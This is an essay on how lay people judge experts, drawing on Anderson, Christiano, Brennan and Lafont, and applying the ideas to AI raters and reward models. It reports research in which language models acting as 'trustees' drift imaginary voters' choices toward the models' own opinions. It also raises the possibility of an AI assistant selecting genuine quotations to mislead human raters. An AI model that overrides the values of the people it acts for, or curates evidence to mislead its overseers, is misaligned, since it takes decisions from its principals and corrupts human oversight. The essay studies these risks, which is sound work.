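Landa worries that once people find speakers they rightly trust, they tend to become those speakers' regular audience and hear arguments for only one side. Someone who generally likes a party's policies may keep supporting a particular policy because they have never heard the argument that would change their mind. Following a trusted speaker may therefore help people take the right position more often but make it harder for them to learn why that position is right or when it is wrong.

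### Believing experts and following their recommendations

Governments usually ask citizens to act as well as believe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, they asked people to stay at home. Bennett (2022) argues in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* that to follow a recommendation, a person must believe the facts behind it and also have reason to think that the expert understands what matters to them.

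Bennett adapts a medical case to show the difference between believing an expert's facts and accepting the expert's advice. A 43-year-old woman with breast cancer accepts everything her doctor tells her about the tumour and the possible treatments. The doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will mean months of great discomfort. The patient has recently divorced and gone back to work. She can reject the advice while still accepting the facts, because she may reasonably suspect that the doctor has considered only the risk to her health and has underestimated how much the job means to her.

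It is enough for the doctor to understand the patient's values and base the advice on them, without sharing them. But Anderson's criteria do little to help the patient find out whether the doctor has done this. Honesty and willingness to answer objections still matter, but a doctor can be a leader in oncology without knowing anything about a patient's priorities. Consensus may even count against the advice. People who feel that universities and health authorities belong to a different social class may take agreement among experts as a sign that the experts share interests with one another but not with them.

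Anderson can reasonably reply that her criteria are for scientific claims, not for decisions about what to do. She says that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements, and that ordinary people are entitled to criticise a theory for leaving out certain values or including bad ones. Citizens can therefore use her test to decide whether the climate is warming, then argue about petrol taxes as equals. She also suggests designing policies that people with different values can accept, and recruiting spokespeople from different backgrounds to explain the science.

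This reply works less well when factual claims depend on value judgments. An epidemiologist building a forecast has to decide whether it would be worse to predict too many infections or too few, and that decision affects the figures the public is asked to believe. Bennett accepts this, but points out that someone may agree with the caution built into a forecast and still reject the policy. Low-paid workers in shops and restaurants, for example, might believe the forecast but suspect that an order to work from home suits office workers better than it suits them. They can use Anderson's test to settle what to believe, but they still have to decide whether to support the order.

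### Misreading the signs

Another objection is that novices can't read the signs as easily as Anderson thinks. Clark points out that a reader must already know what a scientist's opponents said to notice that the scientist is misrepresenting them. Spotting selective use of data may also take extensive research. Debate tends to favour people who speak confidently in their first language, or who can afford to have someone prepare their message. Second-order assessment doesn't solve the problem if using the criteria well requires much of the knowledge that novices lack.

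Bennett defends Anderson against some of this criticism, arguing that critics exaggerate the difficulty when they imagine a wholly ignorant novice facing a knowledgeable expert. People willing to do some basic reading can get better at recognising an evasive answer. Anderson's ladder already gives a low rank to scientists who use their prestige in one field to make pronouncements about another, which some critics worry about. But Bennett concedes that most novices can't be expected to use reviews of the scientific literature, and that credentials are little help when equally eminent scientists from different disciplines disagree, as they might about whether to keep schools open in a pandemic.

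People in Ghana faced a disagreement of this kind in 2015. The country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of Ebola vaccines, but the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of distinguished professors, objected that a trial was unsafe. Parliament suspended the trials amid rumours that they would spread the disease. Anderson's ladder ranks individuals, but these experts spoke through institutions, and many people relied on local radio instead of the web. Her advice to suspend judgement until experts agree would not have helped someone who had to decide whether to volunteer.

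The philosopher Michael Fuerstein argued to Anderson that global warming was a much easier case than the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, because scientists had studied it for decades and nearly all the published research pointed the same way. A web search on the tax claim produced confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that economists did agree that such cuts do not pay for themselves at American tax rates, and that knowledgeable citizens had failed to provide sources where everyone else could learn this.

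Her reply makes lay judgement depend on other people's work. Somebody has to survey the experts, investigate the petitions and write up the findings where the public will see them. This seems right, and it makes her view more plausible as a proposal for institutions than as a description of what citizens already do. Her remedies for politically motivated misreading are less certain. She suggests organised discussions among people who disagree and new norms for reporting, but says researchers have made more progress identifying biases than testing ways to overcome them.

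Clark raises the further difficulty that scientists mostly work in groups. One paper on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider lists 2,926 authors, and no novice could check them all. Even checking every author would not be enough, because a group's reliability also depends on how its members work together. Clark therefore proposes assessing how a group is organised as well as the people in it.

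### Judging an AI system by its record and its makers

Clark mentions that AI systems now contribute to scientific research, but doesn't say how a novice should take them into account when judging a research group. Goldman and Anderson were writing about human experts, so applying their view to human raters of AI is an inference. Raters would then judge an AI system by its record and the company that made it, instead of assessing each answer on its merits.

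A rater who can't check a program of several thousand lines could still ask how often the model's earlier programs of the same kind had failed in use, and whether anyone other than the developer had counted the failures. The rater could also ask what the developer gains if people believe the model is reliable, and what the developer loses if they later discover that it isn't. A lay judge can understand these questions, but it is less clear what would count as evidence of honesty in a model.

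But the answers would be of little use for the task raters usually do. The outputs a rater ranks often come from the same model, and so have the same record and the same maker. A rater who judged only the source would have to rank them equally, which would give the reward model no information about which was better. Judging the source is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, or to an engineer deciding how thoroughly to check its code. They also know whose system it is, which a rater working under a project code name may not.

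## The view that lay judges should set aims and leave the means to experts

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, argues that citizens should choose society's aims, and politicians and experts should find the means. Most citizens could not say what tax on a tonne of carbon dioxide would cut their country's emissions by a fifth, but they may still have firm views on how much they would pay to slow climate change and whether poorer households should pay less.

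Christiano developed this view in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), and a 2012 essay on how experts and citizens should deliberate. The aims include trade-offs between values, so citizens have to say what they would give up as well as what they want. "Protect the climate" would leave a minister free to do almost anything, whereas "cut emissions without making the poorest households worse off" would rule out many carbon taxes. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), Christiano counts rights and fair procedures among these values, as well as outcomes. He excludes aims that conflict with the values underlying democracy.

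One reason to leave the means to experts is the time it takes to learn them. Designing a carbon tax takes years of training in economics, and most people already have a full-time job doing something else. Aims are different because nobody has generally recognised expertise about them. Some people probably reason better than others about justice, but people who disagree about values have no test they could all accept for identifying the better reasoners. Prijić-Samaržija (2015) reports in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* that Christiano thinks if the well educated had more power, many people would conclude that educated people's interests counted for more too.

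Citizens rarely state their aims directly, and mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civic groups have put together (Ivanković 2015, *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*). They also influence what experts study. If rural drivers complain that a fuel tax would ruin them, some economists will look into what those drivers would pay. Citizens' remaining task is to judge whether officials have pursued the chosen aims, which critics have found the easiest part of the theory to attack.

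### How citizens keep experts to their aims

An economist designing the carbon tax might care more about raising revenue than about protecting poor households, and few voters would notice from reading the bill. Christiano relies on four mechanisms to keep experts faithful to citizens' aims and policy in line with good research.

People are more willing to advance each other's aims when they have similar backgrounds and political views, which Christiano calls solidarity. A party of poorer voters will probably employ economists who share its concerns, so those voters have some reason to trust them. Solidarity makes experts more loyal but no more competent, so Christiano also relies on competition. Economists working for a rival party will look for evidence that the tax's designers ignored, such as a study showing that the tax would fall heavily on people in badly insulated homes.

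Citizens could not follow this dispute unaided. But an economist can explain much of it to a policy analyst, who can explain much of that to a politician or a specialist journalist, who can explain the main points to the public. Christiano calls this "overlapping understanding". Each person in the chain knows enough of the neighbouring subject to catch some errors and evasions, though presumably something is lost at each step. The remaining mechanism is sanctions. Experts may lose their reputation, political support or post when their errors or disloyalty come to light.

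The mechanisms depend on one another. Sanctions require somebody to find the error. Rival experts do most of that work, and they will miss an error that their whole profession shares. The mechanisms also work better for people who can afford experts. If low-paid tenants have no organisation of their own, perhaps no economist will check how the carbon tax affects their rents. Christiano worries about this inequality. He cites research suggesting that American politicians respond more equally to rich and poor in districts with strong unions, and that union members know more than other workers about issues that matter to both. He would give workers more say in running firms so that they learn about law and policy through their jobs, as managers and lawyers already do.

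Prijić-Samaržija has a different worry, which is that the public might know nothing about the four mechanisms. Even if they all worked perfectly and produced a good carbon tax, the people paying it would then be trusting its designers blindly. Prijić-Samaržija wants citizens to have evidence that the experts and the checks on them are reliable, which would bring back second-order assessment of the kind Anderson proposed. Christiano has since conceded something similar, and now calls his earlier model incomplete because citizens also need "reasonable confidence" that society is pursuing the aims they chose.

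### Can voters tell whether their aims were served?

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher who would give more power to knowledgeable voters, doubts that citizens can have this confidence. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), he contrasts them with a yacht owner who cannot sail. The owner can tell whether the captain has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but voters have no such simple check. In his example, voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment then doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in terrible conditions.

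Similarly, emissions might fall after a carbon tax because of a recession or a mild winter. To know what the tax achieved, voters would have to know what would have happened without it, and that takes the social science Christiano says they lack. Parties also offer policies along with their aims, so a voter comparing a party that wants a carbon tax with one that would subsidise wind farms is already choosing between means. Voters could ask experts whether a party had done its job, but Brennan replies that if voters were good at choosing between experts, they probably wouldn't need Christiano's scheme.

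This last step doesn't follow, because recognising with help that a policy has failed is easier than designing one that will work. Christiano points out that people rely on mechanics and doctors without understanding their reasons. Surveys find people about as ignorant of what is in their food and how their machines work as they are of politics, yet they manage their lives reasonably well. Their success depends on whether their sources are reliable. A voter who wants lower emissions can follow an environmental group with the same aim, and its staff can estimate what emissions would have been without the tax. Brennan's argument shows that citizens can't judge alone whether a policy has failed. Christiano's division between aims and means works only where parties, unions and campaign groups do much of this judging for them and do it honestly.

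Brennan also doubts that citizens are any more competent about values than about means. He says that many students in introductory classes, including those Christiano used to teach, could not grasp the basic issues of political philosophy even with their grades at stake. But Christiano's argument doesn't assume that citizens choose aims well, only that there is no acceptable way of ranking citizens by how well they do so. A political philosophy exam is also a poor test of whether people know how much more they would pay for heating.

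### Experts who word the options

Citizens who know their aims still have to express them, usually by answering a question that someone else wrote. Ivanković argues that citizens therefore still have to get things right when experts are brought in. They can misstate their aims, and politicians can misread them.

Ivanković draws on the philosopher Jamie Kelly's work on framing effects, which occur when different descriptions of the same options lead people to choose differently. In an example adapted from Kelly, a government could ask voters whether to raise the carbon tax by 2%, or whether to maintain last year's 2% rate of increase. The tax would be the same either way, but Kelly expects "maintain" to win more support because people tend to prefer things as they are. An official who knew this could choose the wording that gets the answer they want, then claim to be carrying out the public's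 aims.

The order of questions matters too. Ivanković recalls student occupations in which everyone could speak and vote, but the organisers began with the issues they thought important, and the rest came up hours later, when people were tired.

Ivanković would keep Christiano's division but add specialists in framing to its experts. Somebody has to word the question, so keeping experts away from it would not free citizens from framing. The specialists would remove loaded wording and help citizens spot it, and rival experts would monitor them. He would also have citizens deliberate more, citing James Druckman's finding that framing effects shrank when people saw competing descriptions of a problem and then discussed them. Kelly considers the evidence on competing frames inconclusive. The proposal is sensible, but the public would have another group of experts to monitor, and more deliberation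 would use up some of the time that the division was meant to save.

### Aims that depend on their price

Brennan's other objection is that people can't choose sensibly between aims without knowing what they would have to give up for each. Suppose a government proposes a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, and a poor household's spending causes 8 tonnes of emissions a year. The household would pay $400, and a voter who cares about the poor might decide that protecting them matters more than cutting emissions now. But suppose the government would share out the revenue equally, and the average household causes 12 tonnes. Every household would get back $600, so the poor household would gain $200. (These figures are invented and ignore any change in what people buy.) The voter's values haven't changed, but the two aims no longer conflict. The voter needed to know that a rebate was possible and that poor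 households cause lower emissions than average to choose sensibly between them.

People can also care about the means themselves. Some would object to a ban on petrol cars as a loss of freedom, even if it cut emissions as cheaply as a tax.

Christiano can count the objection to a ban as an aim, since he includes rights among the values citizens choose. On costs, he expects citizens to rethink their aims once they see what pursuing them has led to, and he lets experts reject aims that conflict with scientific findings. Experts might explain what each option would cost, let citizens choose, and work out the details, after which citizens would reconsider. This is a good reply, but it gives up the idea that citizens can set aims while knowing nothing about means. It also makes citizens' power harder to measure, because if learning about rebates changes what voters want, giving them what they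 originally asked for no longer shows that they are in charge.

### What raters are for

AI developers face a similar choice about how much to leave to raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters might have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, though he does not discuss Christiano.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured prospective raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Designers can overrule a rater in this role when they disagree.

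In the evidence role, raters tell designers something the designers might not know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence because they disagree with it are being irrational.

Raters with authority can settle a question because of whom they represent, even if their answer can't be shown to be correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". To have this authority, the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, which a lone contractor is not, and the developer probably also has to agree to accept their decision.

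Competence matters most when raters supply evidence about facts. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows why. If 101 raters independently judge whether a dose is correct, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With a 40% chance each, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and hiring more raters will lower that figure further.

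It matters much less when a representative panel decides whether a chatbot should recommend policies at all. That question has no independently correct answer for the panel to get wrong, and removing the less educated members would weaken the panel's claim to represent the public. But members still have to understand the question, and its wording can sway them as it sways voters. Coyne also limits their discretion, so a panel deciding what counts as harmful must settle on a reasonable view of harm.

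One of Coyne's own examples shows that authority and fact can be hard to separate. He would let representatives decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question of who won has a correct answer, and a panel could vote to have the chatbot withhold it.

Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing, instructing and checking raters differently for each. His recommendations would apply roughly as follows to a chatbot's answer about a carbon tax.

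| Question about the answer | Role | Suitable raters | If raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tone too formal? | Extension | People who share the designers' taste | Take the majority view |
| Is the estimate of household costs right? | Evidence about facts | People who know energy economics | Take the majority view |
| Would rural readers find it insulting? | Evidence about a community | A representative sample of rural readers | Record the percentages |
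| Should the chatbot tell people to support the tax? | Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Use a fair rule, such as majority vote |

A single rating of which answer is better mixes these questions. If the developer hires economists to check the costs, their opinion of the tax will also affect the score, although nobody chose them to represent the public. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", so they had to guess whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne also warns that a company might present its raters as independent while keeping control of the result, and so appear less responsible for any harm.

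Separate ratings cost more to collect, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone or neutrality. Coyne points out that a single rating also contains a hidden weighting. He leaves open who should set the weights. Christiano would presumably want the public to set them, since they involve trade-offs between values.

Collective Constitutional AI comes closer to Christiano's division than ordinary rating does. In constitutional AI, the designers write principles and a language model applies them in place of human raters. In the collective version, a representative group of people chooses the principles. These people then face Brennan's problem, because they can't easily tell whether the model has followed a principle such as "be fair to both sides" in millions of conversations.

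### Delegates and trustees

An AI system acting for someone could do what that person would do or what it estimates would be best for them. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. Political theorists use "trustee" for the kind of representative Burke described and "delegate" for one who votes as the constituents would.

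In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, which newer models have since replaced. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Each model then voted on behalf of these people on ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and five on which experts largely agree, such as restricting carbon emissions.

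As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. The researchers combined the scores using a weight w between 0 and 1:

benefit = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score.

The trustee voted for whichever outcome had the higher benefit. In another version, the model scored six successive five-year periods. Maria, an imaginary voter, was a Republican who looked after her elderly parents. A Claude model predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. It scored the outcome if healthcare passed at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the outcome if it failed at 75 and 50. With these scores, the trustee votes no if the short term gets more than half the weight and yes if the long term does.

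When the researchers gave most weight to the long term, the votes generally moved towards expert opinion. Claude Sonnet voted to restrict carbon emissions for 68% of the profiles as a delegate and 98% as a trustee. But GPT-4o's votes for more immigration also rose, from 66% to 98%, and experts don't agree on immigration. Before the experiment, the researchers asked each model for its own view without giving it a biography. Across the contested policies, the votes' agreement with that view rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. The change was largest for Republican profiles, where votes matched the model's own view 19% of the time when it acted as a delegate and nearly 62% when it acted as a trustee.

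Fulay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. The evidence for better-informed votes is weaker than it looks. The models' own views already matched expert opinion on the policies where experts agreed, so votes that drifted towards the model's view would also have moved towards the experts. To distinguish better information from bias, researchers would need issues on which a model disagrees with the experts. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether they would have wanted a trustee.

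The trustee also did more than find the means to people's aims. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, was a Republican in poor health who believed in self-reliance. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it favoured the pension because she needed the money, which put her financial security ahead of her belief in self-reliance. Under Christiano's division, an AI system would ask Margaret how much security she would give up for self-reliance, then work out which pension policy fitted her answer. She could tell whether it had understood her, but she would need an economist to check its forecast of each policy's effects.

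## The view that less should not be asked of the judge

Judging by results, judging whom to trust and setting aims each leave lay people with less to judge. Jason Brennan doubts that citizens could even tell whether officials had served their aims, and would give more of the judging to people who know more. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would leave it with citizens and help them do it better, because she thinks that people who merely submit to others' decisions don't govern themselves.

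### The right to a competent decision

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, begins with three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant were guilty, because of how the jury decided. He compares the juries to a physician who prescribes a drug because a witch doctor found its name in a handful of alphabet soup. The physician wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

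Brennan generalises from such cases to a "competence principle". Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if those who decided to do so were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made the decision incompetently or unreasonably. Voters choose governments that tax, imprison and go to war, and citizens who voted the other way can't opt out, so Brennan concludes that the principle applies to voters too. A vote gives someone a small amount of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to that power.

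Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) developed this into a case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022) describes the forms it might take. The simplest is an exam for voters, perhaps the one immigrants take to become US citizens. A government could also give educated people extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed, or give a council of people who had passed a test the power to veto laws but not to make them.

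The comparison with juries supports less than Brennan wants, because it could equally support giving voters what courts give jurors. Jurors are lay judges who need no knowledge of law or forensic science before the trial. The court gives them the evidence, the arguments on both sides and days to consider them. Brennan's inattentive jurors are at fault for ignoring all this, but nobody presents voters with a comparable case.

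Other critics doubt that an exam would pick the right people. Kogelmann points out that well-informed voters could still choose racial segregation, so competent voters also need to know what is morally permissible and be willing to act on it. An exam can test knowledge of economics but not motives, because selfish people will lie about theirs. He doubts that an electorate chosen for knowledge alone would do better than a democracy, but he concedes that it might and thinks the question needs more evidence.

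In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue that knowledgeable people don't necessarily vote better than others, even if knowledge improves each person's vote. Similarly, statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because they were at high risk to begin with. Suppose political knowledge adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of choosing the better housing policy. Affluent people are more likely to acquire it, but without it they would choose correctly only 45% of the time, because many own homes and gain from high prices. Everyone else would choose correctly 60% of the time without it. An exam that affluent people passed and others failed would then select voters who are right 55% of the time and exclude voters who are right 60% of the time.

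These figures are invented. Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody has good reason to expect epistocracy to do better than democracy, since people disagree about which votes were correct. They don't claim it would do worse. Two other papers give some reason to take the worry seriously. Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, notes that the most knowledgeable people tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisanship tends to corrupt political thinking. Gunn (2019), in *Against Epistocracy*, adds that Brennan doesn't explain why experts would avoid errors as damaging as voters' errors.

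In a blog post, *Would Democracy Benefit from More Competent Voters?* (2020), Brennan concedes that voters' ignorance matters less than he thought in 2011, but he also asks critics to imagine a magic wand that would make nearly all voters more ignorant and irrational. Almost everyone he asks agrees that waving it would do harm, and that a wand with the opposite effect would do good. This is good evidence that his critics think knowledge helps. But a wand changes voters, whereas an exam only selects among them, and Ingham and Wiens's objection is to selection. The thought experiment therefore supports educating voters more than it supports excluding them.

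### Careful voters who are still wrong

*Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) shows that even educated voters who reason well can fail as a group. In one example, a candidate may have dementia, but few voters would see a clear sign of it even if it were true.

Suppose there is an even chance that the candidate is unfit for office. Using the probabilities in Cato's model, each voter independently has a 30% chance of seeing a warning sign if the candidate is unfit, and a 10% chance if the candidate is fit. A voter who sees a sign should conclude that

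P(unfit | sign) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%,

and vote against the candidate. A voter who sees no sign should conclude that

P(fit | no sign) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%,

and vote for the candidate. If the candidate is fit, 90% of voters get it right. If the candidate is unfit, only 30% do, and a large electorate is almost certain to make the wrong choice.

Nobody in this example is ignorant, biased or misled. Each voter is right 60% of the time on average, which is better than guessing, but the majority elects the candidate whether or not the candidate is fit, so it is right only half the time. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply, because it requires voters to have a better than even chance of being right whichever answer is true. An electorate of experts who saw the same signs would fail too. Cato points out that people voting at random would at least reject half of the unfit candidates,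 though also half of the fit ones.

Better evidence would help, and so would counting votes differently. About 30% of voters oppose an unfit candidate and about 10% oppose a fit one, so rejecting every candidate opposed by more than 20% would nearly always give the right result. Cato doesn't propose this rule. It would work badly in real elections, because any minority larger than 20% could block any candidate, but it might suit someone counting ratings of AI.

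### Lafont's objection to deference

Lafont's objection would stand even if the experts were always right. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she criticises proposals that require "blind deference". She defines the term more fully in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics (Lafont 2020). People defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who tosses a coin between candidates defers blindly, but one who leaves highly technical rules to a party does not, if there is some reason to think that the party shares the voter's values and aims.

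Lafont asks for more than evidence of expertise, though she doesn't expect citizens to check every decision. She argues that people who accept a decision only because it is probably correct are deferring blindly, however good their evidence, because a correct decision may go against their own values. By that standard, Anderson's tests of a scientist's expertise and honesty would not be enough to justify obeying that scientist's policy.

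Lafont thinks self-government requires people to be able to endorse the laws they live under as their own, which takes some grasp of the reasons for them. Suppose a majority approves editing the genes of human embryos. The reason might be that editing is harmless, or that it is risky but saves enough lives to justify the risk. These reasons have different implications for other policies. Someone who knows only that the majority is probably right can't tell which implications to accept, so they can't yet endorse the law as their own, even if they obey it.

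The political theorist Robert Goodin asked Lafont about citizens who care above all that decisions are correct. She replied that even they could not make a decision their own without knowing how it fitted their other beliefs. Her reply is persuasive for decisions about embryos, abortion or pensions, but less so for the permitted level of lead in drinking water, where most people want the same thing and would happily accept the right number from whoever knows it.

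### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot and give them balanced information, moderators and time for discussion. This gives citizens much of what courts give jurors. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, sees the attraction of these assemblies but opposes letting them make binding decisions.

Supporters say that an assembly mirrors the population and also reaches better-informed judgements. Lafont argues that the second claim undermines the first. A random sample may think like the public when it arrives, but deliberation is meant to change its members' minds, and afterwards they no longer think like everyone else. If supporters reply that informed opinion matters more, they need to explain why a panel of experts, or one that included some foreigners, would not be better still. When an assembly is divided, citizens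 who weren't there can't assume that they would have sided with the majority, because the minority heard the same evidence.

This argument concerns an assembly's right to decide, not its members' competence. A case in British Columbia suggests that ordinary people can judge policy in detail. In 2004 the Canadian province chose 160 people by lot from those willing to serve, and asked them whether to change its voting system. Over about eleven months, mostly at weekends, they studied the systems used elsewhere, held 50 public hearings and designed two alternatives. They voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, over a system that combined local seats with party lists, and then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province.

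In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% did. The wording and the campaigns had changed, so the fall is hard to interpret, but it fits Lafont's warning that an assembly can learn a great deal without the public learning with it. People also dispute whether the members made the right choice, since they disagree about what a voting system is for. But the members produced a detailed proposal on a subject most voters never study.

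Supporters of selection by lot reply to Lafont that citizens have little control over elected politicians either. One of them, discussing her book on the website Equality by Lot, adds that many policy and legislative questions, even important ones such as the details of trade treaties, will never get wide public debate. Lafont can answer that voters at least choose a party because its values seem close to theirs, but this may be a very weak reason to expect them to agree with the party on obscure questions.

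She proposes using assemblies to provoke debate. A minority could point out that a representative group came to share its view after hearing the evidence, which would give everyone else a reason to reconsider. She objects to people with no opinion voting as an assembly recommends, because this could turn 65% support into a misleading 80%.

### Choosing better raters

Brennan's and Lafont's arguments are about politics, so applying them to AI is an inference. The counterpart of Brennan's exam is replacing lay raters with specialists or AI graders. This is much easier to defend than taking away someone's vote, since nobody has a right to be a rater. On factual questions, a developer can test prospective raters on examples whose answers it knows. That largely avoids the problem Ingham and Wiens describe, because the developer selects raters for their correct answers rather than their qualifications.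 The problem returns when there is no agreed answer, as with tone or political balance, because doctors or economists may share tastes and opinions as well as knowledge.

Cato's problem affects specialists too. Suppose 30% of engineers would notice a security flaw in a long program, and 10% would wrongly suspect one in a sound program. A majority vote would approve both programs. A developer would catch most of the flaws by instead investigating any program that more than 20% of a large group of engineers objected to.

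Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared human raters with an AI rater at Google DeepMind, then combined them. The raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The researchers took the correct answers from high-quality human raters. The human raters being tested came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and the researchers had not selected them for skill at checking facts. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

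Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI did worse than a majority vote of the raters. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest.

| Who judged | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
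| Raters alone (majority vote) | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters judging the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters judging the 280 after seeing its evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Using unassisted raters for the 280 sentences corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced. This gain is modest and may be smaller on other sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. If AI raters improve, lay people may also outperform them on fewer sentences.

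### Giving raters help

The approach in the last row of the table is closer to what Lafont wants for citizens, because it improves the judge. Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help worked by giving nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and a tenth group no help.

Only one version significantly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. It showed raters the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was correct, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance).

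Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the researchers had warned them that it could make mistakes. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance but didn't help them either, perhaps because there was so much to read.

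The help also stopped working as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard cases, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 84.5% in the table, because raters from earlier rounds could take part in that experiment. For a developer with a stable workforce, training raters might help as much as giving them an assistant.

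A rater who adopts the AI's verdict, reasoning or stated confidence is trusting one AI system's testimony about another's work. The quotations require less trust, because they came word for word from web pages the rater could open. But the AI chose what to search for and which passages to show, so the rater still depends on it not to leave out a page that would have changed the verdict. Jain and colleagues did not test what happens when a lone assistant selects genuine quotations to mislead.

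## Whether voters judge results well

Voters who judge officials by results need to see the results before they vote and connect them to the right officials. Political scientists have tested whether real voters do this, mostly in the United States. In the best-known attack on voters' abilities, *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels (2004) argued that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks, as long as someone can blame the government for causing the harm or failing to relieve it. If voters mistake luck for skill, elections become worse at both selecting and sanctioning officials.

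The economy is a poor test of this claim because growth depends on both skill and luck, which even economists struggle to separate. Achen and Bartels therefore looked for misfortunes that no president could have caused.

### Shark attacks in New Jersey

Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Holidaymakers stayed away, and resorts along the shore were about three-quarters empty in high season. President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels compared his vote in the four counties that depended on beach tourism with his vote in 16 others, allowing for how each county had voted in 1912 and for the urban party organisations that had since turned against him. Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the beach counties than this comparison predicted. Within one of them, Ocean County, they compared towns on the shore with towns just inland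 and found a gap of about 10 points.

In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016; published in the Journal of Politics in 2018), Fowler and Hall first looked beyond New Jersey, matching all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 with county election returns. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote for the president's party in the county where it happened by 0.5 points on average. That is less than a sixth of the New Jersey figure, and it was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

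The New Jersey analysis requires a researcher to decide which counties the sharks affected, how to allow for party machines and whether to leave any county out, as Achen and Bartels had left out Essex County. Fowler and Hall then reran the analysis with 396 combinations of these choices. Wilson's loss was smaller than in the original analysis in 91% of them and was not statistically significant in 74%.

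Fowler and Hall's most damaging evidence came from elections with no recent fatal shark attack. They compared coastal and inland counties in 593 such cases, each a presidential election in one state. With no shark effect to find, a sound test would show a statistically significant gap in about 5% of cases. They found one in 27%, and in 32% the gap was at least as large as the one in New Jersey. Votes in coastal counties often shift together for reasons unrelated to sharks, so the original test greatly understated how often a gap as large as New Jersey's would occur by chance.

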